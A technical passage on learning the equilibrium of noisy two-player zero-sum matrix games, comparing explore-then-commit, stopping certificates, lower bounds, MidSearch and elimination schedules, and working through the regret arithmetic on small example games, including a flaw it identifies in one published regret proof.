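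In their simulations, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis avoid negative values by summing the absolute difference between the game's value and the payoff in each round. One sweep of the example game then adds 0.7 to the total. A round at (2,2) still adds only 0.1, although both players are making mistakes there and could gain 0.6 between them by switching.

Negative Nash regret is a real gain when the opponent is a separate party. Zhang's learner chooses only the rows, and it uses the extra payoff it earns from an unbalanced opponent to offset the losses from its estimation errors. A designer responsible for both players cannot do this.

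### Where the √T worst case comes from

For the one-column game, putting the best k back into the loss bound gives

$$\min\Big\{T\Delta,\;\; \Delta + \frac{c\sigma^2}{\Delta}\Big(1 + \max\Big\{0, \ln\frac{T\Delta^2}{c\sigma^2}\Big\}\Big)\Big\}.$$

A tiny gap Δ causes little loss, because even playing the wrong action for all T rounds loses only TΔ. A large gap also causes little loss, because a few plays reveal it. The loss is largest when the gap is a few times σ/√T, where σ/√T is about the size of the error in an average over the whole game. Such gaps are too small to find quickly but large enough for the losses to add up over T rounds.

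The constant follows from writing Δ as $x\sqrt{c}\,\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. For x above 1, the bound becomes

$$\Delta + \sqrt{c}\,\sigma\sqrt{T}\;\frac{1 + 2\ln x}{x},$$

and the fraction is largest at x = √e ≈ 1.65, where it equals about 1.21. The loss is therefore at most Δ + 4.85σ√T with the published exponent and Δ + 2.43σ√T with the sharper one. Garivier and colleagues' more exact analysis of normal payoffs with σ = 1 gives Δ + 2.04√T. All three limits apply only if the designer knows the gap and chooses k to suit it.

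Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis tested their formula on a game of this kind. The column player had one action, and the row player had two, with mean payoffs 0 and −Δ. The horizon was 1,000 rounds, σ was 0.5, and they averaged 100,000 runs for each Δ between 0 and 1. The regret was consistent with the bound but fluctuated near Δ = 0.1, which they attribute to a sudden rise in k.

The formula gives k = 1 until the gap passes 4σ/√T ≈ 0.063. k then rises to 368 at a gap of about 0.10, where exploration uses 736 of the 1,000 rounds. With normal noise, the expected regret is about 29 just below the threshold and about 16 just above it, then rises to 47 near Δ = 0.17, where the bound is 70. The experiment confirms that the bound is reasonably close for two slot machines. It does not test the step that is new in a matrix game, because with one column the saddle point is the row with the higher average.

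### When the designer does not know the gap

The formula for k requires the gap Δ, which a designer who does not know the payoffs rarely knows. Guessing too high or too low increases the loss. If the designer of a one-column game assumes a gap of 0.3 and uses 102 plays per row, but the true gap is 0.07, then with normal noise the players commit to the worse row 16 per cent of the time and lose about 1,100 on average over 100,000 rounds. A cautious designer who assumes a gap of 0.05 in the four-pair example game would play each pair 2,209 times. The players would lose about 2,650 during exploration, roughly twenty times the loss limit with k = 102.

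A designer can choose k without guessing the gap. In the one-column game with gaps up to 1, exploration adds at most k to the regret. The wrong-commitment term of the sharper bound is at most $T\sigma\sqrt{2/(ek)}$ for any gap, a value it reaches at Δ = σ√(2/k). For σ = 1/2 and T = 100,000, the sum of these two limits is smallest at k ≈ 772, where it is about 2,300. Guarding against the hardest gap can mean exploring too long for an easier one. If the gap were 0.3, exploration with k = 772 would add 232 to the regret, while a designer who knew the gap could have kept the total below 34.

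This k and the guarantee both grow like $T^{2/3}$, and Perchet and colleagues prove that no scheme with two groups can guarantee slower growth for all gaps. Adding one intermediate test lowers the exponent from 2/3 to 4/7, up to logarithmic factors. Garivier and colleagues call fixed designs "hopeless" for unknown gaps because no single k keeps the regret logarithmic across all gaps.

In the larger simulations by Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, methods that drop action pairs during exploration had lower regret than the fixed-k procedure. The horizon was 10,000 rounds, and in each run they drew k at random from a list running from 100 to 2,500 in steps of 25. The average k was therefore 1,300, so in a game with four pairs the players explored for 5,200 rounds on average, and with the largest k they never committed. The simulations show that dropping pairs beats an arbitrary k, but they don't show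 how it compares with a well-chosen one.

### When the estimated matrix has no saddle point

Both misidentification bounds limit the chance that the estimated matrix has a saddle point in the wrong place, but not the chance that it has no saddle point, which leaves no pair to commit to. In the example game this happens 8 per cent of the time after one play of each pair, because one diagonal of the estimated matrix has two 1s and the other has two 0s.

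The problem is worse in larger games with little data. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites Goldman's formula for the expected number of saddle points in an n-by-n matrix of independent random entries, (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. *Finding the saddlepoint faster than sorting* (2023) notes that a matrix has at most one strict saddle point, so when all the entries differ, the formula also gives the probability that one exists. That probability is 2/3 for two actions per player, 0.3 for three, and about 1 in 9,000 for ten. If the noise is much larger than the payoff differences in a ten-by-ten game, the estimated matrix will almost certainly have no saddle point for the players to commit to.

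More data does not always help. Consider the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's only saddle point is (1,1), so it meets the assumption of a unique pure equilibrium. The smallest Δ is 0.2, at (2,1), and the sharper formula gives k = 208 for T = 100,000. The chance of committing to a wrong pair is then negligible. However, the two entries in column 1 are equal, so the average at (2,1) exceeds the average at (1,1) in about half the runs. When it does, the estimated matrix almost certainly has no saddle point, and increasing k does not change this.

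A designer can avoid the problem by requiring the true saddle point to remain a saddle point in the estimates. This happens if the average for the equilibrium (i\*, j\*) is above the other averages in its column and below the others in its row. The probability that this condition fails is at most the sum of $e^{-kg^2/(4\sigma^2)}$ over those other entries, where g is the difference between the entry's true payoff and the equilibrium payoff. This bound also covers the case where the estimates have no saddle point. In the example game both differences are 0.3, the same as the smallest Δ, so 102 plays per pair give a failure probability of at most 0.0002. In the matrix with the tie, one difference is zero, so the bound never falls below 1.

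The procedure also needs a rule for when the estimated matrix has no saddle point. The players could choose the row with the largest minimum average and the column with the smallest maximum average. These always exist, and they give the saddle point whenever there is one. In the matrix with the tie, they give (1,1). The rule is reasonable if the designer is sure that the true equilibrium is pure. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, it would commit the players to a fixed pair of actions from which at least one of them could gain by deviating.

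Akash and Gajane instead solve a linear program on the estimated matrix, which gives equilibrium strategies, pure or mixed, for any matrix. If every interval contains the true entry, the row player then loses at most twice the confidence radius per round, as in the fixed-count result of Maiti and colleagues. After 102 plays per pair in the example game, the 99 per cent radius for all four entries is 0.18, so the loss limit is 0.36 per round. This is more than the 0.3 per round the row player would lose by committing to (2,1), because the limit applies to every matrix and does not depend on the gaps.

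## Stopping when the estimates identify the equilibrium

With confidence intervals that hold at every sample count, the designer no longer has to guess the gap. The players explore until the intervals separate enough to show which action pair is the equilibrium, and then they commit. The stopping test must never accept a wrong pair while the intervals hold.

### The certificate

Write L(i, j) = Â(i, j) − r(i, j) for the lower limit of an entry's interval and U(i, j) = Â(i, j) + r(i, j) for its upper limit. The players may commit to the pair (i\*, j\*) as soon as

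$$L(i^*, j^*) > U(i, j^*) \;\text{ for every } i \ne i^*, \qquad U(i^*, j^*) < L(i^*, j) \;\text{ for every } j \ne j^*.$$

The candidate's whole interval must lie above every other interval in its column and below every other interval in its row.

Suppose all the intervals contain their true payoffs. Then for every other row i,

$$A(i^*, j^*) \ge L(i^*, j^*) > U(i, j^*) \ge A(i, j^*),$$

so the candidate is the largest entry in its column. The same steps along the row, with the inequalities reversed, make it the smallest entry in its row, and an entry with both properties is a saddle point. Because the inequalities are strict, the game has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed. If the column player put any probability on a column other than j\*, the row player could earn more than the value by playing i\*, and the matching argument rules out any other strategy for the row player.

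If the players use the radius that covers every count up to T, they commit to a wrong pair with probability at most δ, even if they run the test after every round.

The test and the proof use only the entries in the candidate's row and column. In the example game, the payoff at (2,2) could be 0 or 1 instead of 0.6, and (1,1) would still be the saddle point. In a game with ten actions on each side, the certificate uses 19 of the 100 entries, but the players do not know at the start which 19 they will need.

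If the designer is sure that a saddle point exists, even fewer intervals have to hold. Suppose the true saddle point is (i\*, j\*) and the test passes for a pair (i, j) in a different row and column. The test's two conditions give U(i\*, j) < L(i, j) and U(i, j) < L(i, j\*), so U(i\*, j) < L(i, j\*). But the true payoff at (i\*, j) is at least as high as the one at (i, j\*), so some interval in row i\* or column j\* must not contain its true payoff. The same holds if the wrong pair shares a row or column with the true one. Counting each direction of error separately, only m + n kinds of error can cause a false certificate, while the usual union bound covers 2mn. In a ten-by-ten game, this reduces the required plays per pair from 476 to 425.

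### The example game with equal counts

When the players sample all four pairs equally, every radius is the same, and the certificate for (1,1) requires both estimated gaps to exceed two radii. The true gaps are 0.3, so with accurate averages the test passes once the radius falls below 0.15, at 405 plays per pair. Noise can make it pass earlier or later. By a normal approximation, a single check passes in about half of all runs at 460 plays per pair, in about 96 per cent at 600, and in almost all at 800.

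In the worst case that the intervals allow, the test passes much later. Each average can be wrong by a full radius r, so the estimated gap may be as small as 0.3 − 2r. This still exceeds 2r once r is below 0.075, which takes 1,618 plays per pair. If the intervals hold, the test must have passed by then.

Exploring for 405 plays per pair adds 486 to the combined external regret and takes about four times as long as the 102 plays per pair that suffice when the designer knows the gap. The mixture radius of Howard and colleagues removes much of the excess, because it falls to 0.15 after 177 plays.

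### A stricter test that also handles mixed equilibria

The certificate can only confirm a saddle point. If the game has none, the test keeps failing and the players never learn why. In their work on sample complexity, Maiti and colleagues give a stopping rule for games with two actions on each side that covers both cases. The players sample every entry once per step and compute the smallest of the four differences between adjacent estimates, $\tilde\Delta_{\min}$. They keep sampling until

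$$1 \le \frac{\tilde\Delta_{\min} + 2r}{\tilde\Delta_{\min} - 2r} \le \frac{3}{2},$$

which is the same as requiring the smallest difference to be at least ten radii. If the estimated matrix then has a saddle point, they return it. If it has none, they continue with a separate procedure for mixed equilibria.

In the example game the smallest adjacent difference is 0.2, between (1,2) and (2,2), so the radius has to fall to 0.02.

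| Test | Radius needed | Plays per pair | Rounds | Combined external regret from exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, accurate averages | 0.15 | 405 | 1,620 | 486 |
| Certificate, worst case if intervals hold | 0.075 | 1,618 | 6,472 | 1,942 |
| Ten radii, accurate averages | 0.02 | about 22,750 | 91,000 | 27,300 |
| Ten radii, worst case if intervals hold | 0.0167 | about 32,760 | 131,000 | longer than the game |

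The stricter rule uses 91,000 of the 100,000 rounds to reach an answer that the certificate gives after about 1,620, so it needs about 56 times as many. Requiring ten radii instead of two accounts for a factor of 25. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from including the 0.2 difference in column 2, which doesn't affect where the saddle point is. If the payoff at (2,2) were 0.8, equal to the one above it, (1,1) would still be the saddle point and the certificate would still pass near 405 plays, but the ten-radii test would never pass because the smallest difference would be zero.

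The extra samples matter for the mixed case. An estimated difference can be wrong by at most two radii, so when it is at least ten radii, the error is at most a fifth of the estimate. Maiti and colleagues deduce that the ratio of the estimated to the true smallest difference lies between 5/6 and 5/4. For a game without a saddle point, the same bounds hold for the quantity D = A(1,1) − A(1,2) − A(2,1) + A(2,2), which measures how strongly each player's best action depends on the other's choice. Their procedure for mixed equilibria takes a number of further samples inversely proportional to the estimate of D.

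The earlier mixed game, with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, shows why a weaker test is not enough. Its smallest adjacent difference is 1/3. With the radius used for the example game, the intervals on one diagonal separate from those on the other after about 328 plays per pair, which proves that no saddle point exists. But the radius is then 1/6, so the estimate of D, whose true value is 1, could be wrong by as much as 2/3, and a sample size based on it could be badly off. When the smallest difference is ten radii, after about 8,190 plays per pair, the error is at most about 0.13.

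Both tests use the same intervals, so a designer can run them together without using any more of δ. The players commit as soon as the certificate passes, and the ten-radii test matters only in games where the certificate does not pass.

### How few samples could be enough

Four hundred plays per pair seems like a lot when the gaps are 0.3. *Identify the Nash Equilibrium in Static Games with Random Payoffs* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2017) proves a lower bound on the number of plays needed by any method that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, including in games with no pure equilibrium.

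In the example, the proof compares the original game with a second one that differs only at (2,1), where the mean payoff is slightly above 0.5 instead of 0.2, so (1,1) is no longer a saddle point. A reliable method must name (1,1) with probability at least 0.99 in the original game and at most 0.01 in the second, and only outcomes at (2,1) help it tell the games apart. The average evidence in one outcome is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two payoff distributions, which is about 0.193 for outcomes that are 1 with probability 0.2 in one game and 0.5 in the other. The method must therefore play (2,1) at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/0.193 ≈ 19 times on average.

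The same argument gives 19 plays for (1,2) and 17 for (1,1), about 55 rounds in total. For normally distributed payoffs the divergence is gap²/(2σ²), so the usual form of the bound has 1/gap² terms.

The certificate with equal sampling takes about 29 times as many rounds as this bound. The largest part of the difference comes from the logarithm, which is 18.2 in the radius and 3.7 in the bound. The certificate also requires each radius to shrink to half the gap instead of the whole gap, which adds a factor of four. The players also spend a quarter of their rounds on (2,2). Some of the difference is unavoidable, since the bound treats each entry as if the players already knew all the others.

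The argument gives no bound for entries outside the row and column, because changing a payoff there cannot move the equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues prove that some plays on these entries are still unavoidable, since it is not known at first which entries they are. Their proof relabels the rows and columns, so that a method that avoids the wasted plays under one labelling must make some under another. The resulting bound stays finite however long the game lasts. For the example game it is less than 0.003 plays, so it shows that the waste cannot be zero but gives little indication of its size.

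Their own algorithm, LUCB-G, splits the problem into m + n searches, one for the smallest entry in each row and one for the largest in each column. In each round it works on one row and one column. If the estimated matrix has a saddle point, the algorithm picks the row and column that meet there. Otherwise it picks the unresolved row and column it has worked on least. It stops when the intervals show that one entry is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, which is the certificate. If it resolves every row and column without finding such an entry, it stops and reports that no pure equilibrium exists.

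Zhou and colleagues tested LUCB-G on two simulated five-by-five games with payoffs of 0 or 1. It needed fewer plays than a baseline that samples every pair equally. In the game with a saddle point, the number of plays outside the equilibrium's row and column levelled off as δ shrank.

### Finding the right row and column in a large game

LUCB-G begins by playing every pair once, and its guarantee includes a term that grows with mn. In a game with a thousand actions on each side, that means a million plays before the search begins, while the lower bound involves only 1,999 entries. Maiti and colleagues close most of this gap in their later paper on pure exploration. Their algorithm finds the saddle point with probability at least 1 − δ, for payoffs between −1 and 1 and noise with σ = 1, after at most

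$$c_0\, H_1 \,\ln\!\Big(\frac{mn \ln H_1}{\delta}\Big)\ln(mn)$$

samples. Here H₁ is the sum of 1/gap² over the equilibrium's row and column, and c₀ is a constant. Apart from the logarithms, this matches the lower bound.

The core of the algorithm is a procedure called MidSearch, which halves the game repeatedly. When at least as many rows as columns remain, it works as follows:

1. For each column, estimate a value somewhere between the median and the top quarter of its entries. A random sample of the entries is enough, so the cost does not grow with the length of the column.
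2. Pick the column where this value is lowest.
3. Sample every entry of that column and discard the half of the rows with the lowest averages.

When more columns than rows remain, MidSearch swaps their roles. It picks the row with the highest middle value and discards the half of the columns with the highest averages in that row. Once only two rows and two columns remain, it samples all four entries and returns the saddle point.

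Each time MidSearch cuts half of the rows, it keeps the equilibrium's row. At most about a quarter of the entries in the equilibrium's column can be close to the equilibrium payoff, because otherwise H₁ would be larger. The median of that column is therefore well below the equilibrium payoff. MidSearch picks a column whose median is about as low or lower, so at least half of its entries are also well below the equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium payoff is the smallest in its row, so that row's entry in the chosen column is not one of them, and MidSearch keeps the row.

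The sample sizes depend on a typical gap, which the players do not know, so the full algorithm starts by guessing that the gap is 1. After each run of MidSearch, a procedure called Verify samples only the candidate's row and column to check that the candidate is the best reply in both. If this check fails, the algorithm halves the guess and starts again. Halving the guess multiplies the number of samples by four, so the last attempt uses most of the samples.

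MidSearch is a poor choice for a small game. In the example game, the typical gap is 0.3, and the first guess below it is 0.25. At that guess, the published constants, scaled to σ = 1/2, require about 2,190 plays of each pair, more than five times the 405 that the certificate requires with equal sampling. In larger games, each repetition of the middle-value estimate draws 474 random entries from a column, which saves nothing when the column has only ten entries.

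Maiti and colleagues compared the methods on matrices they designed to be misleading. In each, the saddle point has a payoff of 0.5. One other entry in its row and one in its column differ from it by a small amount, and the rest of that row and column differ by 0.1. A second entry on the diagonal looks like an equilibrium because its row total is high and its column total is low. Every method had the same budget, 50 times a version of H₁.

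With 32 actions on each side and a smallest gap of 0.05, equal sampling found the saddle point in 99 of 300 trials and LUCB-G in 121. Exp3-IX, a general-purpose bandit algorithm run separately for each player, found it in 282. Equal sampling plays each entry about 166 times within the budget. If outcomes are 0 or 1, an average over that many plays has a standard error of 0.039, which is too large to reliably detect a gap of 0.05.

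With 1,024 actions on each side, MidSearch was almost always correct. Tsallis-INF, another algorithm that each player can run alone, became less accurate as the smallest gap fell from 0.1 to 0.0125. These results come from an optimised MidSearch that eliminates more aggressively than the version in the proof and sets its guess of the gap from the budget.

Ito and colleagues dispute part of this comparison. They prove that the ratio of Tsallis-INF's regret to the lower bound is at most of order √max(m, n), ignoring logarithms, whereas the trend in those experiments suggests that it grows without limit as the smallest gap shrinks. When they reran the algorithm on a 256-by-256 game of the same kind, the ratio fell and then rose as the smallest gap varied, and its minimum was close to where their theory predicts.

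Tsallis-INF has no stopping test. Its users take the most frequently played actions as the answer, but to know when that answer is reliable, they need a rough value for a quantity that depends on the unknown gaps. MidSearch controls both players and produces a certified answer.

### When the designer knows that an equilibrium exists

The lower bound of Zhou and colleagues relies on altered games that may have no saddle point. If the designer can rule out such games, entries outside the equilibrium's row and column can become useful.

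The clearest case is the dueling bandit, in which a learner compares K options in pairs and sees only which one wins. Each entry of the matrix is the probability that one option beats another. An option that beats every other more than half the time is a Condorcet winner and corresponds to a saddle point on the diagonal with payoff 1/2. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume that a winner exists, so the learner can identify it by showing that every other option loses to some option more than half the time.

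Suppose there are three options. Option 1 beats option 2 in 51 per cent of duels and option 3 in 90 per cent, and option 3 beats option 2 in 90 per cent. The certificate requires showing that option 1 beats option 2. That gap is 0.01, so it adds 1/0.01² = 10,000 to the sum of 1/gap². But the learner can easily rule out option 2 as the winner because it loses to option 3, and option 3 because it loses to option 1. Both of these gaps are 0.4, so the sum of 1/gap² over them is only 12.5. The single-entry argument behind the lower bound fails here because, if option 2 beat option 1 slightly more than half the time, the three options would form a cycle with no winner, which the learner has already excluded.

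This route takes more samples when there are many options, because the learner has to find a strong opponent for each losing option. Saad and colleagues separate the samples needed to find informative comparisons from those needed to certify them. If s of the K opponents beat an option by a clear margin, the learner must look through about K/s of them to find one. Certifying takes the fewest samples with the strongest opponent, but finding the strongest may take longer than finding a good one. Their algorithm balances finding and certifying without knowing the matrix in advance. Up to logarithmic factors, it never needs more samples than the method that checks only the winner's comparisons, and they prove matching lower bounds.

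In the example game, knowing that a saddle point exists does not help in this way. Only a comparison with (1,1) can rule out (1,2) as the saddle point, because 0.8 is the largest entry in its column, and only a comparison with (1,1) can rule out (2,1), because 0.2 is the smallest entry in its row. Both comparisons have a gap of 0.3, as in the certificate.

### Ties, a tolerance and a cap

The test never passes when a gap is zero, as long as the confidence intervals hold. In the earlier matrix with a tie, whose rows are (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.3), the intervals for (1,1) and (2,1) both contain 0.5, so they always overlap and the players explore for the entire game. Near-ties have the same effect. With 100,000 rounds and four action pairs, each pair gets at most 25,000 plays, and the test will usually not pass for any gap below about 0.038.

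Published methods often rule out ties by assumption. Zhou and colleagues require all payoffs to be different. Maiti and colleagues require strict gaps in the equilibrium's row and column, because H₁ is infinite without them. On a tied game, their full algorithm would usually keep halving its guess, since the routine inside Verify does not settle on a best action when two are equally good.

The remedy is to accept a pair that is nearly an equilibrium. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis call a pair (i\*, j\*) an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching. To certify this from the intervals, the players check that

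$$U(i, j^*) - L(i^*, j^*) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i \ne i^*, \qquad U(i^*, j^*) - L(i^*, j) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } j \ne j^*.$$

Each left-hand side is an upper bound on what a player could gain by switching, so the result follows directly. When the counts are equal and the averages are accurate, a gap of g satisfies this test if 2r ≤ g + ε, while the strict certificate requires 2r < g.

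A tolerance alone does not say when to stop in a game whose equilibrium is mixed, because then no pair may qualify. The designer therefore also needs a cap on exploration. The fixed-count result of Maiti and colleagues provides one. After

$$K = \frac{8\sigma^2 \ln(4mn/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

plays of each pair, the equilibrium of the estimated matrix, pure or mixed, is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The other δ/2 pays for the intervals that the players use before the cap. The stopping rule in the 2023 paper has the same cap, with mn = 4 and σ = 1.

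For the example game with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 1,476 plays per pair, or 5,904 rounds. The cap also reduces the number of plays the earlier tests need, because the intervals have to cover only 1,476 counts instead of 100,000. Even with half the failure probability, the strict certificate passes near 326 plays per pair instead of 405. The test with tolerance passes near 183, but it proves only that neither player can gain more than 0.1 by leaving (1,1).

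For smaller gaps, whether the players stop before the cap depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the strict certificate usually passes before the cap only if both gaps exceed about 0.14, while the tolerant test usually passes if they exceed about 0.04. In the tied matrix, both tests usually fail and the players explore until the cap. Suppose the average at (2,1) is then 0.02 higher than the average at (1,1), and the other two averages are accurate. The estimated matrix has a mixed equilibrium in which the row player uses row 1 about 40 per cent of the time and the column player uses column 2 about 4 per cent of the time. In the true game the row player could gain about 0.01 per round by switching to row 1, far less than the permitted 0.1.

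The cap grows quickly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.05 it is 5,903 plays per pair, which takes nearly a quarter of the game, and below about ε = 0.024 it no longer fits within the 100,000 rounds. No method avoids this growth on tied games. Maiti and colleagues prove, for σ = 1, that any method that finds the value of such a game to within ε needs at least ln(1/(30δ))/(36ε²) samples on average. The result applies to the tied matrix above with the players' roles exchanged. The constant in this bound is several hundred times smaller than the one in the cap, so a much shorter exploration phase may be possible, but halving ε still quadruples the requirement.

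## Dropping action pairs while exploring

Equal sampling keeps playing pairs that the data have already ruled out. In the example game, each play of (2,2) adds 0.6 to the combined external regret, and after about a hundred plays of every pair there is little doubt that (2,2) is not the equilibrium. An elimination method stops playing such pairs and uses the rounds for those that could still be the equilibrium. The second algorithm of Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis does this without knowing the gap.

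### Guessing the gap and halving the guess

The schedule comes from *UCB Revisited* (Auer and Ortner, 2011), which studies slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1. A learner that knew the gap could calculate how long to sample. Without knowing it, the learner guesses a gap of 1, samples long enough to detect a gap of that size, discards the machines that look clearly worse, halves the guess and repeats. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the method as a way to avoid explore-then-commit's $T^{2/3}$ regret when the gap is unknown.

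Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis start the guess at 4σ, because sub-Gaussian payoffs have no upper limit that could serve as the first guess. In phase s, counting from 0, the guess, the number of plays per surviving pair and the tolerance are

$$\hat\Delta_s = \frac{4\sigma}{2^s}, \qquad k_s = \left\lceil \frac{16\sigma^2}{\hat\Delta_s^2}\ln\frac{T\hat\Delta_s^2}{16\sigma^2} \right\rceil = \left\lceil 4^s \ln\frac{T}{4^s} \right\rceil, \qquad \varepsilon_s = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T/4^s)}{k_s}} \le \frac{\hat\Delta_s}{2}.$$

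The σ cancels from k_s, so the number of plays depends only on the horizon. Noisier payoffs widen the tolerance instead.

At the end of the phase, the players drop every pair (i, j) for which some other row looks better by more than the tolerance, or some other column does:

$$\max_{i'} \hat A(i', j) - \hat A(i,j) > \varepsilon_s \quad\text{or}\quad \hat A(i,j) - \min_{j'} \hat A(i, j') > \varepsilon_s .$$

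When one pair is left, they play it for the rest of the game.

If two averages are each computed from k_s plays, noise shifts their difference by more than ε_s in a given direction with probability at most $4^s/T$. Auer and Ortner allow the same failure probability for each interval, but they compare two separate intervals, so they need twice as many plays for the same threshold.

k_s means different things in the listing and the regret proof. In the listing, the players play each surviving pair k_s times in every phase, so k_s would count only the plays in that phase, while the proof uses k_s for the total number of times each pair has been played so far. Auer and Ortner's listing explicitly uses the total, as does the table below.

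### The example game, phase by phase

The last two columns give the approximate chance that the players have dropped a pair by the end of each phase when T = 100,000 and σ = 1/2. The chances are the same for (1,2) and (2,1).

| Phase | Guessed gap | Total plays per surviving pair | New plays | Tolerance | (2,2) dropped | (1,2) dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 0.98 | 0% | 0% |
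| 1 | 1 | 41 | 29 | 0.50 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 140 | 99 | 0.25 | over 99% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 471 | 331 | 0.125 | about 100% | about 100% |

Phase 0 can drop a pair only if one pair wins all twelve points and a neighbour wins none. The pair (2,2) tends to be dropped first because the column player could gain 0.4 by switching actions there, while the largest such gain at the other two wrong pairs is 0.3. After phase 2, only (1,1) remains in about two-thirds of runs. In nearly all the others, one wrong pair also remains and is played another 331 times, which adds about 99 to the regret.

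On average, exploration adds about 190 to the combined external regret, compared with 486 for the certificate with equal sampling and 122 for a designer who knows the gap and plays each pair 102 times. Under the fresh-count reading, the totals become 12, 53, 193 and 664, and the average added regret rises to about 260.

Elimination also works when a tie prevents the certificate from ever passing. In the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.3), (1,1) and (2,1) have the same payoff, so no amount of data can show that (1,1) beats (2,1). The players can still rule out (2,1), because the column player would gain 0.2 by moving from it to (2,2). They usually drop (2,2) by phase 2, so its average comes from at most 140 plays. That is enough for them to drop (2,1) by the end of phase 3 about 95 per cent of the time, which leaves only (1,1). If the designer is sure that a unique saddle point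 exists, the players can identify it by ruling out every other pair, without showing directly that it is an equilibrium.

If the designer is wrong about that, every pair can fail the test and leave nothing to play. More than one pair can also survive, because the schedule ends at phase 7, which requires 29,637 plays per surviving pair, and two pairs that differ by less than about 0.008 may both be left. The published algorithm has no rule for either case. Dropping whole rows by their average payoff doesn't help when the equilibrium is mixed, since the row with the lower average can have most of the equilibrium probability, as Akash and Gajane show.

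### The regret bound

Let Δ be the sum of the two players' gains from leaving a wrong pair, and consider the first phase s whose guess is below Δ/2. The tolerance is then below Δ/4. One player could gain at least Δ/2 by switching, so the pair survives only if noise lowers the estimate of that gain by more than Δ/4, which has probability at most $4^s/T$.

The guess in that phase is still at least Δ/4, because the previous guess was at least Δ/2. Substituting Δ/4 into the formula for k_s limits the number of plays to about

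$$\frac{256\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{T\Delta^2}{256\sigma^2}.$$

Each play loses Δ, which gives a loss of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ for the pair. Mistakes add terms without a logarithm. Keeping the pair for the whole game would lose at most TΔ, and multiplying this by the failure probability gives at most 256σ²/Δ. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis add 512σ²/Δ for the chance that the equilibrium itself drops out. Their bound on the combined external regret is

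$$\sum_{\Delta(i,j) > \lambda}\left(\Delta + \frac{768\sigma^2}{\Delta} + \frac{256\sigma^2}{\Delta}\ln\frac{T\Delta^2}{256\sigma^2}\right) + \sum_{0<\Delta(i,j)\le\lambda}\frac{512\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \lambda T,$$

where Δ inside the first sum stands for Δ(i, j) and λ is any threshold of at least 4σ√(e/T). Pairs below the threshold are too close to the equilibrium to detect in time, and the last term covers the loss from playing one of them throughout.

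The logarithm is ln(TΔ²) instead of ln T because the allowed failure probability quadruples with each phase. This is acceptable because the pairs left in late phases should have small gaps, so a mistake among them loses less per round. Auer and Ortner wanted this improvement for slot machines with many nearly equal arms, where the older ln(T)/Δ bound was worse than bounds that hold even when an adversary chooses the payoffs. For σ = 1/2, the constants 256σ² and 768σ² are 64 and 192, twice those in Auer and Ortner's bound.

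In the example game the first sum is about 4,400, more than twenty times the actual average of 190. Most of the gap arises because the proof has to cover the case where the two players' gains are equal. At (1,2) the column player has the whole gain of 0.3, so the algorithm usually drops the pair in phase 2, whereas the proof assumes the pair stays until phase 4, when it has been played 1,528 times.

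The bound that Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis prove contains a sum over every wrong pair in the matrix, which disappears only in the shorthand O(log(TΔ²)/Δ). They call it tighter than the bound Ito and colleagues prove for Tsallis-INF, partly because they say it avoids a sum over gaps. But the bound of Ito and colleagues adds up 1/gap over only the equilibrium's row and column. In a game with a hundred actions on each side, that is 198 terms instead of 9,999. Logarithmic growth also doesn't require elimination, since Abe and colleagues prove it for a sampling method that never drops anything, also for games with a unique, pure equilibrium.

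Setting the schedule requires knowing the horizon T. When it is unknown, Auer and Ortner start by assuming T = 2. Whenever play continues past the assumed horizon, they square it and restart. This raises the constant on their logarithmic term from 32 to 258.

### Dropped pairs that still matter

The proof uses the current count k_s for both averages in every comparison. This is correct for slot machines because Auer and Ortner compare surviving machines only with each other. As long as the best machine survives, it can be used to rule out all the others, and it has been played as many times as they have.

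In a game, the best reply in row i or column j rules out (i, j), but that reply may be a wrong pair that the players dropped long ago. The test of Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis runs over all rows and columns, so it keeps using the dropped pair's old average, which may rest on far fewer than k_s plays. The tolerance keeps shrinking as if that average were still getting more accurate.

This is a real gap, as a small game shows. Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1, with means

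$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.52 \\ 0.45 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only pure equilibrium is (1,1), and there are no ties. With T = 100,000, phase 1 drops (2,1) if it wins at least 21 of its 41 points, because its average then exceeds the 0 at (2,2) by more than the tolerance. This happens in 26 per cent of runs. In those runs, noise has raised the average of (2,1) to at least 0.51, above its true payoff of 0.45, and the average stays there for the rest of the game.

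Exploration continues because (1,2) is only 0.02 worse for the column player than (1,1). By phase 5 the tolerance is 0.031, and a frozen average of 0.54 or more at (2,1) is usually enough to drop (1,1). By then the players have dropped the equilibrium in about 15 per cent of runs, whereas a single comparison with full counts would fail with probability at most about 1 per cent.

At this horizon the total loss stays within the published bound, which is very loose here, but the bound fails in a longer game. If T is a billion, phase 1 requires 78 plays, and in more than 2 per cent of runs the frozen average is high enough for phase 4 to drop (1,1) and leave only (1,2). In those runs the players lose 0.02 per round for almost a billion rounds, so the expected loss over all runs is more than 400,000, while the bound for this game is about 146,000.

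The example game is not affected. Its two late survivors, (1,2) and (2,1), are both ruled out by (1,1), which is almost never dropped.

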